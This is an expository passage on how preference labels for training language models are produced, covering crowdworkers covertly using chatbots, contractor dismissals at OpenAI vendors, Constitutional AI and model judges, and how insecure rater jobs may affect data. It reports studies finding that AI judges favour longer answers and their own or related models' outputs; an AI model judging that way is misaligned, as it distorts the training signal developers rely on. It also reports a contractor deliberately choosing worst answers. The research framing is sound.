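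## Language models doing the raters' work

A rater's country, age or politics can influence a model only if she does the rating herself. Some raters now ask a chatbot to do the task for them, against their employers' rules. Developers openly use language models for part of the rating. Both practices replace a person's judgment with a language model's, but developers know when this has happened only if they did it themselves.

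### Summaries on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early attempt to measure how often crowdworkers rely on language models. They chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. Around the start of June 2023, they paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words.

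To tell whether a person or a model had written each of the 46 summaries they collected, the researchers trained a classifier on 320 summaries that ChatGPT had produced from the workers' instructions and on human writing from a 2019 run of the same task, before ChatGPT existed. The classifier was right 97 to 99% of the time on texts set aside for testing. It gave 21 of the new summaries (46%) more than a 50% probability of coming from a model. With a stricter cutoff of 98%, the number fell to 15 (33%). The often-repeated "33–46%" comes from these two figures, but the sample is so small that their margins of error together span 20 to 61%.

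The researchers had also recorded workers' keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. It labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. This is weak evidence that the classifier is accurate, because if it had chosen the 15 summaries it attributed to a model at random, it would still have labelled all five as human about 12% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from 13 summaries that involved pasting but shared little text with the original abstract. The classifier attributed ten of them to a model.

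*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up on Prolific four to six weeks later. The researchers gave the task to 161 people and estimated that models wrote 33 to 35% of the summaries. They then divided another 720 workers among nine versions of the task to see what would discourage model use. The estimate was 27.6% for workers under no restrictions and 15.9% for those who were asked directly not to use a model and saw the abstract as an image. Merely asking people to summarise "in your own words" made no significant difference.

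Only 42 of 720 workers, or about 6%, admitted using ChatGPT. They included 11 of the 31 workers whom the strictest signs had identified as users, and 31 of the other 689. The 6% figure is far below the classifier's estimates, so either many users did not admit it or the classifier overcounted. Those who admitted it had finished in 22% less time, which would raise hourly earnings by 28% for anyone paid by the task.

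### Why a click is different from a summary

Writing a summary takes several minutes, and a chatbot removes nearly all of that work, but recording a preference takes only one click. A rater who cares only about speed will finish sooner by clicking at random or picking the longer answer than by consulting a chatbot.

Checks meant to catch guessing may push some raters towards chatbots. If a vendor mixes in gold questions and drops anyone who fails them, a rater who doesn't want to read two long answers can no longer safely guess. A model's verdict would probably get her through, though, because gold questions have obvious answers. Written work, such as the summaries and critiques on Project Lily, adds to the temptation, since it is much closer to the task on Mechanical Turk.

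A click is also harder to investigate, because it contains no text to run a classifier on. The workers in the first two samples had no instructions about language models, whereas vendors forbid their contractors to use them and monitor the contractors' work. The share of preference labels that come from models could be well below a third or well above it, and we can't determine which from the summarising experiments.

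### Later estimates

Answering surveys is a little more like rating than summarising is, because surveys mix written answers with clicks. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of participants recruited from an online research platform said they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended questions. The sample was about 800 Prolific users, according to Stanford GSB. The figure counts everyone who had ever done so, so it doesn't show what share of answers came from models.

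In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs that people were using language models to answer a realistic survey about drones and privacy. In July and August 2025, they recruited Americans whose previous work had an approval rate above 98%, and flagged those who pasted text into several answers or said they had used a model.

| Study | Task and platform | Evidence | Estimated use |
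|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries, Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Text classifier | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
| *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* | Summaries, Prolific, 2023 | Text classifier | 33–35% of 161 summaries |
| Zhang and colleagues | Open-ended survey answers, Prolific | Participants' own reports | 34% had ever used a model |
| Xu and Malkin | Privacy survey, Prolific, 2025 | Pasting and own reports | 8% of 50 people |
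| Xu and Malkin | Privacy survey, Mechanical Turk, 2025 | Pasting and own reports | 83.7% of 49 people |

The two platforms differ greatly, even allowing for the small groups. (With 50 people, an estimate of 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 19%.) About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants connected from closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of the 49 were not separate people. When Prolific users were asked to promise not to use AI, the count fell from four people to none, too small a change to be conclusive. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected model use, but 29% of participants still gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, so blocking chatbots doesn't necessarily get considered opinions from workers who don't want to do the task.

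Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm which participants had used a model, or whether flagged participants had used one for the multiple-choice questions, the part of the survey most like preference labeling. Flagged participants answered six of the nine opinion questions differently from everyone else. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces and less supportive of strict rules for the data. These differences could reflect a chatbot's opinions or people in a hurry clicking indiscriminately.

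*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a model. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. Six of the 44 kept such answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

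These numbers have little bearing on the oldest preference data, because OpenAI and Anthropic collected the labels for InstructGPT and the first helpfulness dataset before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But Anthropic got most of a typical week's comparisons from Mechanical Turk workers, and a company that returned to Mechanical Turk in 2025 would have had good reason to doubt that people were making the choices.

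### Contractors removed from OpenAI projects

Some evidence comes from preference raters themselves. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three contractors said people had been let go for using AI. One said people use it "all the time and people are let go for it all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

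Two of the three had worked for Mercor. Mercor told Cox that it hires experts for their judgment, that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. According to IBTimes Australia, Cox's report contained no detailed reply from OpenAI.

Mercor's statement and the documents firmly establish that the ban exists, but not how many contractors break it. Three anonymous people can each see only a small part of projects this large, and the contractor who described constant use was partly relying on chat channels where workers post a suspicious example and ask whether it is AI. Colleagues usually answer yes, but they are guessing too. The article also doesn't distinguish between parts of the job, and a contractor who has a chatbot polish her written critique may still have chosen the scores herself.

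Contractors who review other people's work have to judge for themselves whether AI was used. One document tells them to consider the overall pattern and forbids detection software such as GPTZero, which it calls unreliable. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues found that GPTZero recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. People aren't good at this either. Xu and Malkin cite an experiment in which human judges did only slightly better than chance.

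Even a fairly accurate reviewer would accuse many innocent people if most contractors obey the rule. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors use a model, and reviewers flag 70% of them along with 5% of everyone else. Of the 115 people flagged, 45, or 39%, did nothing wrong. The signs Cox lists include repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. Raters who naturally write formal English could be at particular risk of false accusation, especially now that people have begun to pick up words that chatbots use often. If such raters come disproportionately from some countries, enforcing the ban would change whose judgments the project collects.

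### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

An earlier episode involved cruder cheating. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 Inc. magazine report on internal Scale AI documents about Bulba Experts, a programme that was supposed to provide Google with work by qualified specialists. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors reportedly flooded the programme with spam, described in the documents as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former workers said that nobody verified degrees, that many spammers still got paid, and that one team received 800 spammers at once.

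A Scale AI spokesperson said the account was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed safeguards that removed spam before anything reached customers. The evidence concerns what contributors submitted. It doesn't show how much of that Google received or used for training, what fraction of the spam came from language models, or whether any of the spam consisted of preference labels.

Some of Scale AI's countermeasures could also have affected the data. According to Inc., the company told managers in memos to refuse or remove contributors from particular countries, among them Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes careful raters in those countries along with spammers.

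### How borrowed verdicts change the labels

When a rater copies a chatbot's choice, the dataset still records the choice as hers. The effect on the labels depends on whether the chatbot's choices match people's.

Suppose 70% of raters would prefer answer A if they judged for themselves, but some instead copy one model, which always makes the same choice for a given pair. The table shows the share of recorded choices that favor A and how often two raters would agree.

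| Raters who copy the model | Share for A if the model picks A | Agreement rate | Share for A if the model picks B | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 58% | 70% | 58% |
| 30% | 79% | 67% | 49% | 50% |
| 60% | 88% | 79% | 28% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Three hundred raters who copy the same model contribute only one opinion between them. When the model sides with the majority, the minority's share of the labels shrinks. When it sides with the minority, only 29% of raters need to copy it to reverse the result. In the row with 60% copying, the labels favour the answer most people would have rejected, yet raters agree slightly more often than they did when nobody copied. Scores on repeated comparisons and gold questions would probably improve too.

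People may follow a model even when they are supposed to exercise their own judgment. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as distrust of vaccines. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. For the New York excerpts, the majority of five people agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and with 81 to 87% when they saw suggestions, depending on how the page presented them. All five endorsed 8% of the labels when working alone and 38% when the page had already highlighted them.

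These people took at least as long as the others and did equally well on questions that tested whether they had understood the task, so they were not clicking through without reading. They also felt more confident. But their conclusions were different. When people worked alone, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the personal motives, with four instances. Among people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, it appeared 19 times and tied for second most common.

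Labelling themes differs from choosing between answers, and Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do. Still, a rater who consults a chatbot to save effort would probably defer to it at least as much as people who received suggestions they hadn't asked for.

Using several chatbots would not restore the missing variety if they tend toward the same answers. Schroeder and colleagues measured the overlap between sets of labels with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone, and Meta's Llama scored 0.44. The two models scored 0.62 against each other. If raters split their questions between those two models, the vendor would see two sets of answers that mostly agreed.

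A model's verdict is sometimes at least as good as a person's. In the Prolific study, the summaries attributed to models retained 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they also resembled one another much more. A rater who asks a model with web access to check the distance from Dallas to Atlanta may well give a better label than one who doesn't check. On questions where reasonable people differ, asking a model doesn't make her label more accurate, and the developer loses the human opinion it was paying for.

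There is also a possible loop, because the chatbot a rater consults may be an earlier version of the one she is training. Take the small tilt from the earlier calculation, where 53% of labels favoured one kind of answer and training at a β of 0.1 turned that into 77% of the model's output. Imagine that in the next round, 30% of raters ask this model for its verdict and that it also favours that kind of answer 77% of the time. The recorded share becomes

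0.7 × 0.53 + 0.3 × 0.77 = 0.60

The same starting model, trained on the new labels, would then give the favoured answer 98% of the time, even though no rater has changed her mind between the two rounds. The example again assumes ideal training. It also assumes that a model's judgments match what it writes, which may not hold.

Several reports on the OpenAI contractors mention model collapse, a different problem in which models trained on text from earlier models gradually lose rare words, facts and styles. A preference label adds no text to the training data, and the answers in RLHF comparisons already come from models. Collapse is a more direct concern where contractors have a chatbot write the ideal answers that a model will imitate. IBTimes Australia rightly notes that Cox's account doesn't prove that collapse has occurred in OpenAI's systems.

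### How Constitutional AI works

Developers who deliberately use model judges can choose the model, write its instructions and test it. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, the best-known early example, replaced human ratings of harm with judgments by a model using a short list of written principles, the "constitution".

The researchers started with an assistant that Anthropic had trained, using human labels, for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. They gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers, then told it to criticise each answer against one principle and rewrite it. They repeated this with other principles, up to four times per request, and trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.

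Next, the new model wrote two answers to each request, and a model judge compared them. The judge saw the conversation, one of 16 principles chosen at random, and the answers as options A and B. Instead of collecting a single choice, the researchers read off the probability the judge gave to each letter. If it gave "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the label for A became

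0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

Training a reward model on that label would push the gap between the two scores toward 1.10. In one version, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, which almost always moved its probabilities close to 0 or 100%. The researchers therefore limited them to between 40 and 60%, which caps the target gap at 0.41.

Finally, they fitted a reward model to about 183,000 of these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the assistant, as in ordinary RLHF. The whole procedure is often called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

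The judge does not tire, even after a hundred thousand comparisons. But a principle that calls for the less harmful answer is as brief as the instructions Anthropic once gave its raters, and it leaves open what counts as harm. In the earlier project, that was mostly left to the raters' judgment, whereas here it is left to the judge's, which depends on its pretraining and whatever feedback shaped it.

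In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one model to summarise using human labels and another using a model judge's labels. People preferred the summaries from the model trained on human labels to the starting model's 73% of the time, and those from the model trained on the judge's labels 71% of the time. When people compared the two trained models with each other, they preferred each about equally often. This is strong evidence that model judges are useful, although two equally popular models may still differ on the questions where people disagree.

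### Model judges in current practice

Developers also use models to extend a small set of human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how this works for a family of public reward models. The model acting as judge receives nearly the same guideline as the human raters, along with a description of the type of request and how controversial it is, up to eight already labeled comparisons, and the new pair. Early in the project, the judges included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and open models from Meta and Alibaba. The researchers later added systems that can search the web, for more complex tasks.

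The guideline for human raters included sentences about using language models and web search, which the researchers deleted from the judges' copy. The distinction between human and model ratings can therefore be unclear even in projects that set out to combine them openly.

In September 2025, Wired reported on internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using human raters of Google's AI products to train a system that could rate answers in their place. According to Business Standard's summary of the report, workers feared "they are being set up to replace themselves". More than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products had just lost their jobs, many of them "super raters" with a master's degree or doctorate. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* notes that it was unclear whether the system was good enough to take over. The layoffs are poor evidence that the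 system was good enough, because some of the workers blamed their dismissal on complaints about pay and conditions.

Elsewhere, developers use model judges to score answers against rubrics that experts write. OpenAI's projects can still involve more than 10,000 contractors, which suggests that model judges have so far supplemented human raters more than replaced them.

### How well model judges agree with people

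The frequently cited *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with expert raters on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by always giving the majority's answer. If people divide 80 to 20 on a comparison, two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time, but this judge agrees with a random person 80% of the time. GPT-4's higher agreement rate therefore doesn't show that it judged better than the experts. The statistic that makes such a judge look reliable also reflects a loss of variety, because the judge never expresses the minority's view.

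*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a compatible result for labelling political and social texts. Models agreed more with trained human coders when the coders agreed more with each other, so when a model disagrees with a coder, the text may simply be ambiguous. The researchers also recruited 165 American crowdworkers, who agreed with the coders less than the models did.

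The crowdworkers provided a further test. The researchers measured how divided they were with Gini impurity, which for two labels is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the share choosing the first. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when they split evenly. It was 14 percentage points higher on the texts where models agreed with one another least than on those where they agreed most. A developer might use this to send the comparisons that divide its model judges to people. It would miss the cases where the models agree with one another but not with people, as GPT-4 and Llama tended to on the conversation themes.

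Model judges have biases of their own. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. In the other cases, its choice depended at least partly on which answer came first. Lee and colleagues averaged their judge's verdicts over both orders to cancel this effect.

Language models acting as judges can also favor longer answers. When Zheng and colleagues padded answers by repeating list items in different words, GPT-4 wrongly preferred the padded version in 9% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and an early Claude did so in 91%. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones are unlikely to be misled by such simple padding, though length still biases newer reward models.

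A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a model could recognise its own summaries, the more it preferred them to summaries by people or other models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges also favour models trained on text that the judge or a closely related model had generated. No human rater has this bias, and it matters most when a company uses one of its models to train the next.

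Order effects resemble random error once the developer shuffles the answers. But a language model judge's bias toward longer answers or a familiar style affects every comparison it makes, whereas a team of human raters includes at least a few people with different habits.

### Human ratings inside the model judge

Raters' working conditions don't matter for the comparisons a language model labels, because a model isn't under financial or time pressure and doesn't tire. But people's ratings still enter the process in several other places.

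The judge is usually a chatbot that a developer trained partly on human preferences, so any bias it learned from hurried raters can reappear in its judgments. The documents suggest that Google's automatic rater learned from the judgments of GlobalLogic's contractors, some of whom had 10 or 15 minutes per task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* adds human-checked examples to the judge's instructions. In *Constitutional AI*, crowdworkers still compared the finished models.

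Developers also choose between possible judges by checking them against human labels, which can preserve the effects of raters' haste. Suppose one candidate always picks the more accurate answer and another always picks the more polished one. In half of the test comparisons, the more accurate answer is also the more polished one, and 90% of raters choose it. In the other half, one answer is more accurate and the other more polished. Careful raters choose the more accurate answer in 80% of these cases, but hurried raters choose it in only 40%.

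| Candidate judge | Agreement with careful raters | Agreement with hurried raters |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the accurate answer | 85% | 65% |
| Always picks the polished answer | 55% | 75% |

A developer who tests candidate judge models against labels from hurried raters will choose the wrong model. That model will then favor polish over accuracy in every comparison it labels, even without the time pressure the raters faced.

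The test is even less informative if the raters have been consulting models. If a judge agrees with people 65% of the time, but 30% of raters simply copy its verdicts, the measured agreement is

0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 = 0.755

Schroeder and colleagues found a larger version of this effect. GPT-4's score against human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the labelers had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose by a similar amount when the labelers had seen Llama's suggestions, although neither model had become better at the task.

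Model judges make it less expensive to give human raters more time. Suppose a developer needs a million labels and pays people $5 for each, or $5 million in total. Giving the raters four times as long per label at the same hourly wage would add $15 million. If a model judge produces the labels and people supply only 5,000 to instruct and test it, the same extra time adds $75,000. But each human label then helps determine 200 others on average, so the developer risks more by limiting the raters' time.

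## Whether insecure work makes worse alignment data

A developer that needs fewer human labels can give its raters more time and better pay, but the raters may still not know whether they will have work next week. A job is precarious when a company can withdraw the work, the hours or the pay without notice or reason. This affects well-paid raters too. In *You Could Be Next*, Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 data workers, including a playwright earning $10,000 a month, and described abrupt firings as normal across the industry. A feature from 凤凰网 recounts the same interviews, so it isn't separate evidence. Infobae reports that Outlier's terms let it close any account, even a doctor's, without notice and for any reason.

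Better-paid work can also be less secure. bianet says the Russian company Yandex pays experts much less than Mercor or Outlier but offers more stability, although it too ended a two-year project with one unexpected email to a team of 30. In the survey of US data workers that Communications Workers of America published, independent contractors earned a median of $20.50 an hour and part-time employees $14.60, even though contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime.

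### Why projects stop without warning

The way developers buy data is part of the cause. In Dzieza's account, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which recruits chemists. Work stops while the developer tests the first batch. The developer may then want something slightly different that takes longer to produce, and the vendor, having already quoted a price, cuts pay or shortens the time allowed. Or the developer may want only organic chemists, and the other chemists lose their work. Contractors cost a vendor nothing between tasks, so it has little reason to avoid recruiting too many.

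One former content marketer lost her first Mercor project within days of starting. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. She accepted and worked until she couldn't stay awake. On DataAnnotation, the vendor Surge's platform, people often find out they have lost the work only when they log in and see an empty dashboard.

Mercor told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. This reasonably explains why demand varies, but not why workers should bear all the risk, since a vendor could give notice or pay people to stay available.

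### A survey, dismissals and lawsuits

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, ran the US survey with the advocacy group TechEquity between April and July 2025. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. The 160 respondents worked for 28 vendors, and 15 of them also gave interviews.

| Condition | Respondents' answers |
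|---|---|
| Time with current employer | Median of one year |
| Suspended at some point | 31%, most of them without pay |
| At least three hours a week spent waiting for tasks | 66% |
| Paid while no tasks are available | 30% |
| Standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear | 86% |

The sample was not random, and it included content moderators and people who rate search results, so the figures don't describe preference raters alone. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The text describes the 31% as "nearly a quarter", and it reports that 86% worry about money, although the 63% who often do and the 26% who sometimes do add up to 89%.

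The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) is campaigning for better conditions and addressed the survey findings to policymakers. That interest is no reason to doubt reports of suspensions, which workers are well placed to know about, but it matters more for the claim that workers' lack of control leads to riskier AI systems. The survey asked workers about their jobs and did not examine the labels they produced.

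Some of the union's members had already lost their jobs. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Ricardo Levario and other GlobalLogic raters sent a questionnaire about pay and conditions to about 1,800 colleagues over the company's social channels. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. Levario complained to Hitachi, the parent company. The head of human resources replied just before nine one morning, and Levario had lost his job by one o'clock that afternoon. GlobalLogic later fired two more workers involved in the dispute. Levario and one of them complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects the right to organise, but the board had too few members to act at the time. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that Hitachi was responsible for its own employees.

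Tom's Hardware reported that in the larger round of dismissals that September, some contractors heard that the project was in a "ramp-down", while others alleged retaliation. Both explanations could be true, for different people. A few days earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had cut over 500 data annotators, about a third of its team, and presented this as a move towards specialists. Raters could evidently lose their jobs without having done anything wrong.

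Two lawsuits concern what vendors owe their workers. In one, McKinney v. Scale AI, in San Francisco, Scale AI and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims for unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval, but Infobae reports that the judge had not ruled on final approval by 17 November 2026. Lawyers' fees could take about $4.2 million of the total.

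In White v. Mercor, a Texas case, the plaintiffs accuse Mercor of misclassifying doctors, lawyers and engineers as contractors while setting their rates, controlling their hours and monitoring their screens. They also say it deducted hours before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the dispute to individual arbitration. On 12 November the court ruled on that request and on a motion to dismiss, but it had not published the text by 16 November. Neither case depends on the quality of the workers' ratings.

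### Strain and the appeal of comforting answers

Insecure work could affect the labels by straining raters, increasing turnover, keeping raters quiet about faulty guidelines or reducing their effort. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk develop the first possibility furthest. They propose that raters under lasting psychological strain come to favour answers that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion and delay any advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity".

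Suppose a user writes that her dog has died and she can't face work. One answer is a paragraph about how devastating this must be. Another offers a sentence of sympathy and then suggests asking for a day off. A strained rater would choose the first more often than in a calmer month. This preference differs from sycophancy because the answer needn't agree with the user's beliefs.

The hypothesis combines two ideas from psychology. People judge things partly by how they feel at the time, and people in distress look for closeness and reassurance. The hypothesis also assumes that someone who wants comfort will reward an answer that comforts somebody else. An exhausted rater might just as well find sympathy tiresome and prefer the practical reply.

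Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state five predictions.

| Prediction | What researchers would need |
|---|---|
| The longer raters work with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Vendors' records of individual raters |
| The comforting style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions | Answers from a model |
| Models from different rater populations and conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Models whose rating conditions are known |
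| On distress prompts, affected models validate much more than they redirect | The same |
| On borderline prompts, such as hints of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support instead of a formulaic refusal | The same |

To test the fourth prediction, they would sort a reply's sentences by purpose and calculate

(validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1)

A reply with four sentences of sympathy and one suggestion scores 2.5, and a reply with two of each scores 1.

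Only the first prediction concerns raters directly. The others concern finished models, and a developer could produce much the same results with relaxed raters by telling them to reward warmth towards upset users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that deliberate design is a rival explanation. They plan a pilot study comparing three training stages of Tülu 3, an open model. The pilot can test whether their measures work, but it can't show whether strained people rate differently, because GPT-4o supplied the model's preference ratings on newly generated answers.

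They say they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference raters. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, where the main cause is disturbing material. Raters might carry that strain over from safety work or meet similar material in the prompts they compare. The case that insecurity itself causes distress rests on other research. bianet cites *The Volatility of Microwork*, which links unpredictable supplies of work to psychological distress, mainly among people doing simple, low-paid tasks. Some strain is therefore likely, but the evidence that it pushes preference labels towards comfort is weak.

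### Experience lost through turnover

If raters take four weeks to learn a project's guidelines and typically stay for a year, about 8% of the labels come from raters who are still learning. If they typically stay for eight weeks, that share rises to half.

The survey's median of one year counts only the time so far, so it understates how long people eventually stay. But people have less experience than that with any one set of rules. One GlobalLogic rater had become skilled at judging a model's accuracy and tone when the company changed her tasks without warning, and she now does something different each day. Mercor's contractors told Dzieza that new recruits replaced people who couldn't meet rising demands. When Mercor reopened its video-tagging project for Meta at lower pay, it also deleted the support channels and switched off direct messages, so workers could no longer easily ask a more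 experienced colleague for help.

People with other options are likely to leave first. The freelancer in bianet's article left to look for steadier employment after her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. Those who stay may be unusually committed or short of money, and their judgments could differ from those of the people who left.

Turnover also has advantages. A newcomer may notice a fault that everyone else has got used to, and a changing workforce makes it harder for 20 people to supply most of the data, as they did in Anthropic's first project. Turnover is fairly well documented, but none of these accounts compares the labels of new and experienced raters, so its effect on quality is a guess.

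### Guideline errors that go unreported

In OpenAI's early summarisation project, raters could discuss difficult comparisons with the researchers. At GlobalLogic, according to Fraizer, content moderators are not allowed to ask one another too many questions, although the company expects them to be 97% accurate. The freelancer in bianet's article says team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines, and some posted "No DMs!" on their profiles. Her colleagues did ask questions, so they lacked answers because of management rather than because they were afraid to ask.

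The evidence of fear is better for time limits. A film worker told Dzieza that people who admitted in the chat channel to exceeding a target time were sometimes gone the next day. He began switching off the monitoring software while he read the instructions, and if he ran over, he kept working unpaid. The vendor's records would then show him meeting the target. If enough people do this, an impossible limit looks reasonable, and the manager who set it has no reason to change it.

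A faulty guideline does particular harm because it pushes every obedient rater in the same direction. But it takes only one person to report it. If each of 200 raters has a 2% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98^200 = 98%

If fear reduces each person's chance of reporting a faulty rule to 0.1%, the chance that at least one person reports it falls to 18%. So a faulty rule is likely to survive only if fear keeps nearly everyone from reporting it or managers ignore the reports.

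Workers' testimony makes it credible that insecurity discourages some raters from reporting problems, and the hate speech experiment showed how strongly written rules can change labels. Together, these findings suggest that unreported errors in the guidelines are the most plausible way for insecurity to create a shared bias. But nobody in these accounts describes a particular guideline error that went uncorrected because raters were afraid, or traces its effect on the data.

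### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

A contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox about trying to sabotage the models by choosing answers at random or picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

A few saboteurs probably have little effect on a large project. Suppose careful raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time. A saboteur who picks whichever seems worse will then choose the better one 20% of the time. The better answer's share falls to 79.4% if one rater in 100 does this, and to 74% if one in ten does. Saboteurs can't reverse the result unless they supply more than half the labels. On a team of five specialists, though, a single saboteur lowers the share to 68% and nearly halves the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers, from 1.39 to 0.75.

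Sabotage is easy to catch, since a rater who always picks the worst answer will fail any gold question (one whose correct answer is already known). A discouraged rater who wants to keep the income has more reason to use a shortcut that passes the checks, such as picking the longer answer.

The interview shows that deliberate bad rating happens, but it comes from one anonymous person, and someone with a secure job could also want to sabotage AI. It doesn't show how many raters have stopped trying, or how many of those would try harder with a guaranteed contract.

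### How insecurity could improve the data

Fear of losing work may also make people more careful. Let W be what the job is worth to a rater each week beyond her next best option, q the weekly chance that she loses it whatever she does, and d the extra chance if she is careless. If she thinks only of her own gain, carelessness pays when the effort it saves her is worth more than

W × d / q

a week. The table takes W to be $300.

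| Chance of losing the job regardless | Extra chance if careless | Carelessness pays if the effort saved is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a week | 10% a week | $600 a week |
| 5% a week | 20% a week | $1,200 a week |
| 30% a week | 10% a week | $100 a week |

Threatening to remove careless raters encourages care, especially in those who depend heavily on the income. Projects that end arbitrarily tend to make raters less careful, because a careful rater has less future work to protect. Both count as "insecurity", which is one reason to expect mixed results from research that doesn't distinguish them.

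Raters' beliefs about their risk of dismissal matter as much as the actual risk. Contractors in bianet's article worried that they would lose their place over a single badly rated task, and this belief would give the threat more force than the actual risk warranted. But one worker with a doctorate told the union's researchers that people lost their jobs at random, however well they worked. And if managers mainly threaten slow workers, as several of Dzieza's interviewees report, the safest course for raters is to hurry.

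Vendors can also filter out poor work and replace a generalist with a specialist as soon as a project needs one, which is harder with permanent staff. The film worker's unpaid reading may have given the client more careful work than it paid for. Many raters also want the flexibility. Respondents to the union's survey valued remote work and the freedom to set their own hours, and 34% of them reported a disability. A secure job with fixed hours might exclude some people, and the data would then lack their judgments.

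Models improved while reporters were criticising the conditions of the people who trained them. A linguist who wrote rubrics told Dzieza that by late 2025 he could barely find a question the model couldn't answer. He had been submitting three or four rubrics a week and was now lucky to finish one. This improvement rules out the claim that insecure workers produce useless data, but we can infer little from it about a modest bias. Developers also changed the models, the computing power and the training methods, and a model can get better at linguistics while becoming too comforting or overconfident.

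### An experiment on job security

Large surveys of crowdworkers tend to cover the workers rather than their labels. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European project that collected more than 5,000 responses on how conditions affect data workers' well-being. UCLA Anderson Review, introducing a survey of over 900 Mechanical Turk workers, mentions that mistreatment might impair the resulting algorithms but doesn't measure the effect. Even a survey that measured both insecurity and label quality would have trouble showing that one affects the other, since vendors may give their best raters the steadiest work.

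A randomised experiment would avoid that problem. A vendor could take several hundred contractors who already work without guarantees and offer a random half of them a guarantee of 20 hours a week for 12 weeks, which would leave nobody worse off. Everyone would get the same hourly pay, guideline and comparisons, with no task timer, and the vendor would try to give both groups the same hours. A third group could have a guarantee that lapsed only if they failed quality checks, to separate the effect of the threat of dismissal for careless work from that of knowing the work could end arbitrarily.

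The researchers would compare how often each group chose the longer, more confident or more comforting answer, and how often people made the same choice when shown the same answers again. They could put a deliberate mistake in the guideline and count how many people in each group reported it. They would have to include the labels of people who left early, or the insecure group might look better because its unhappiest members had gone.

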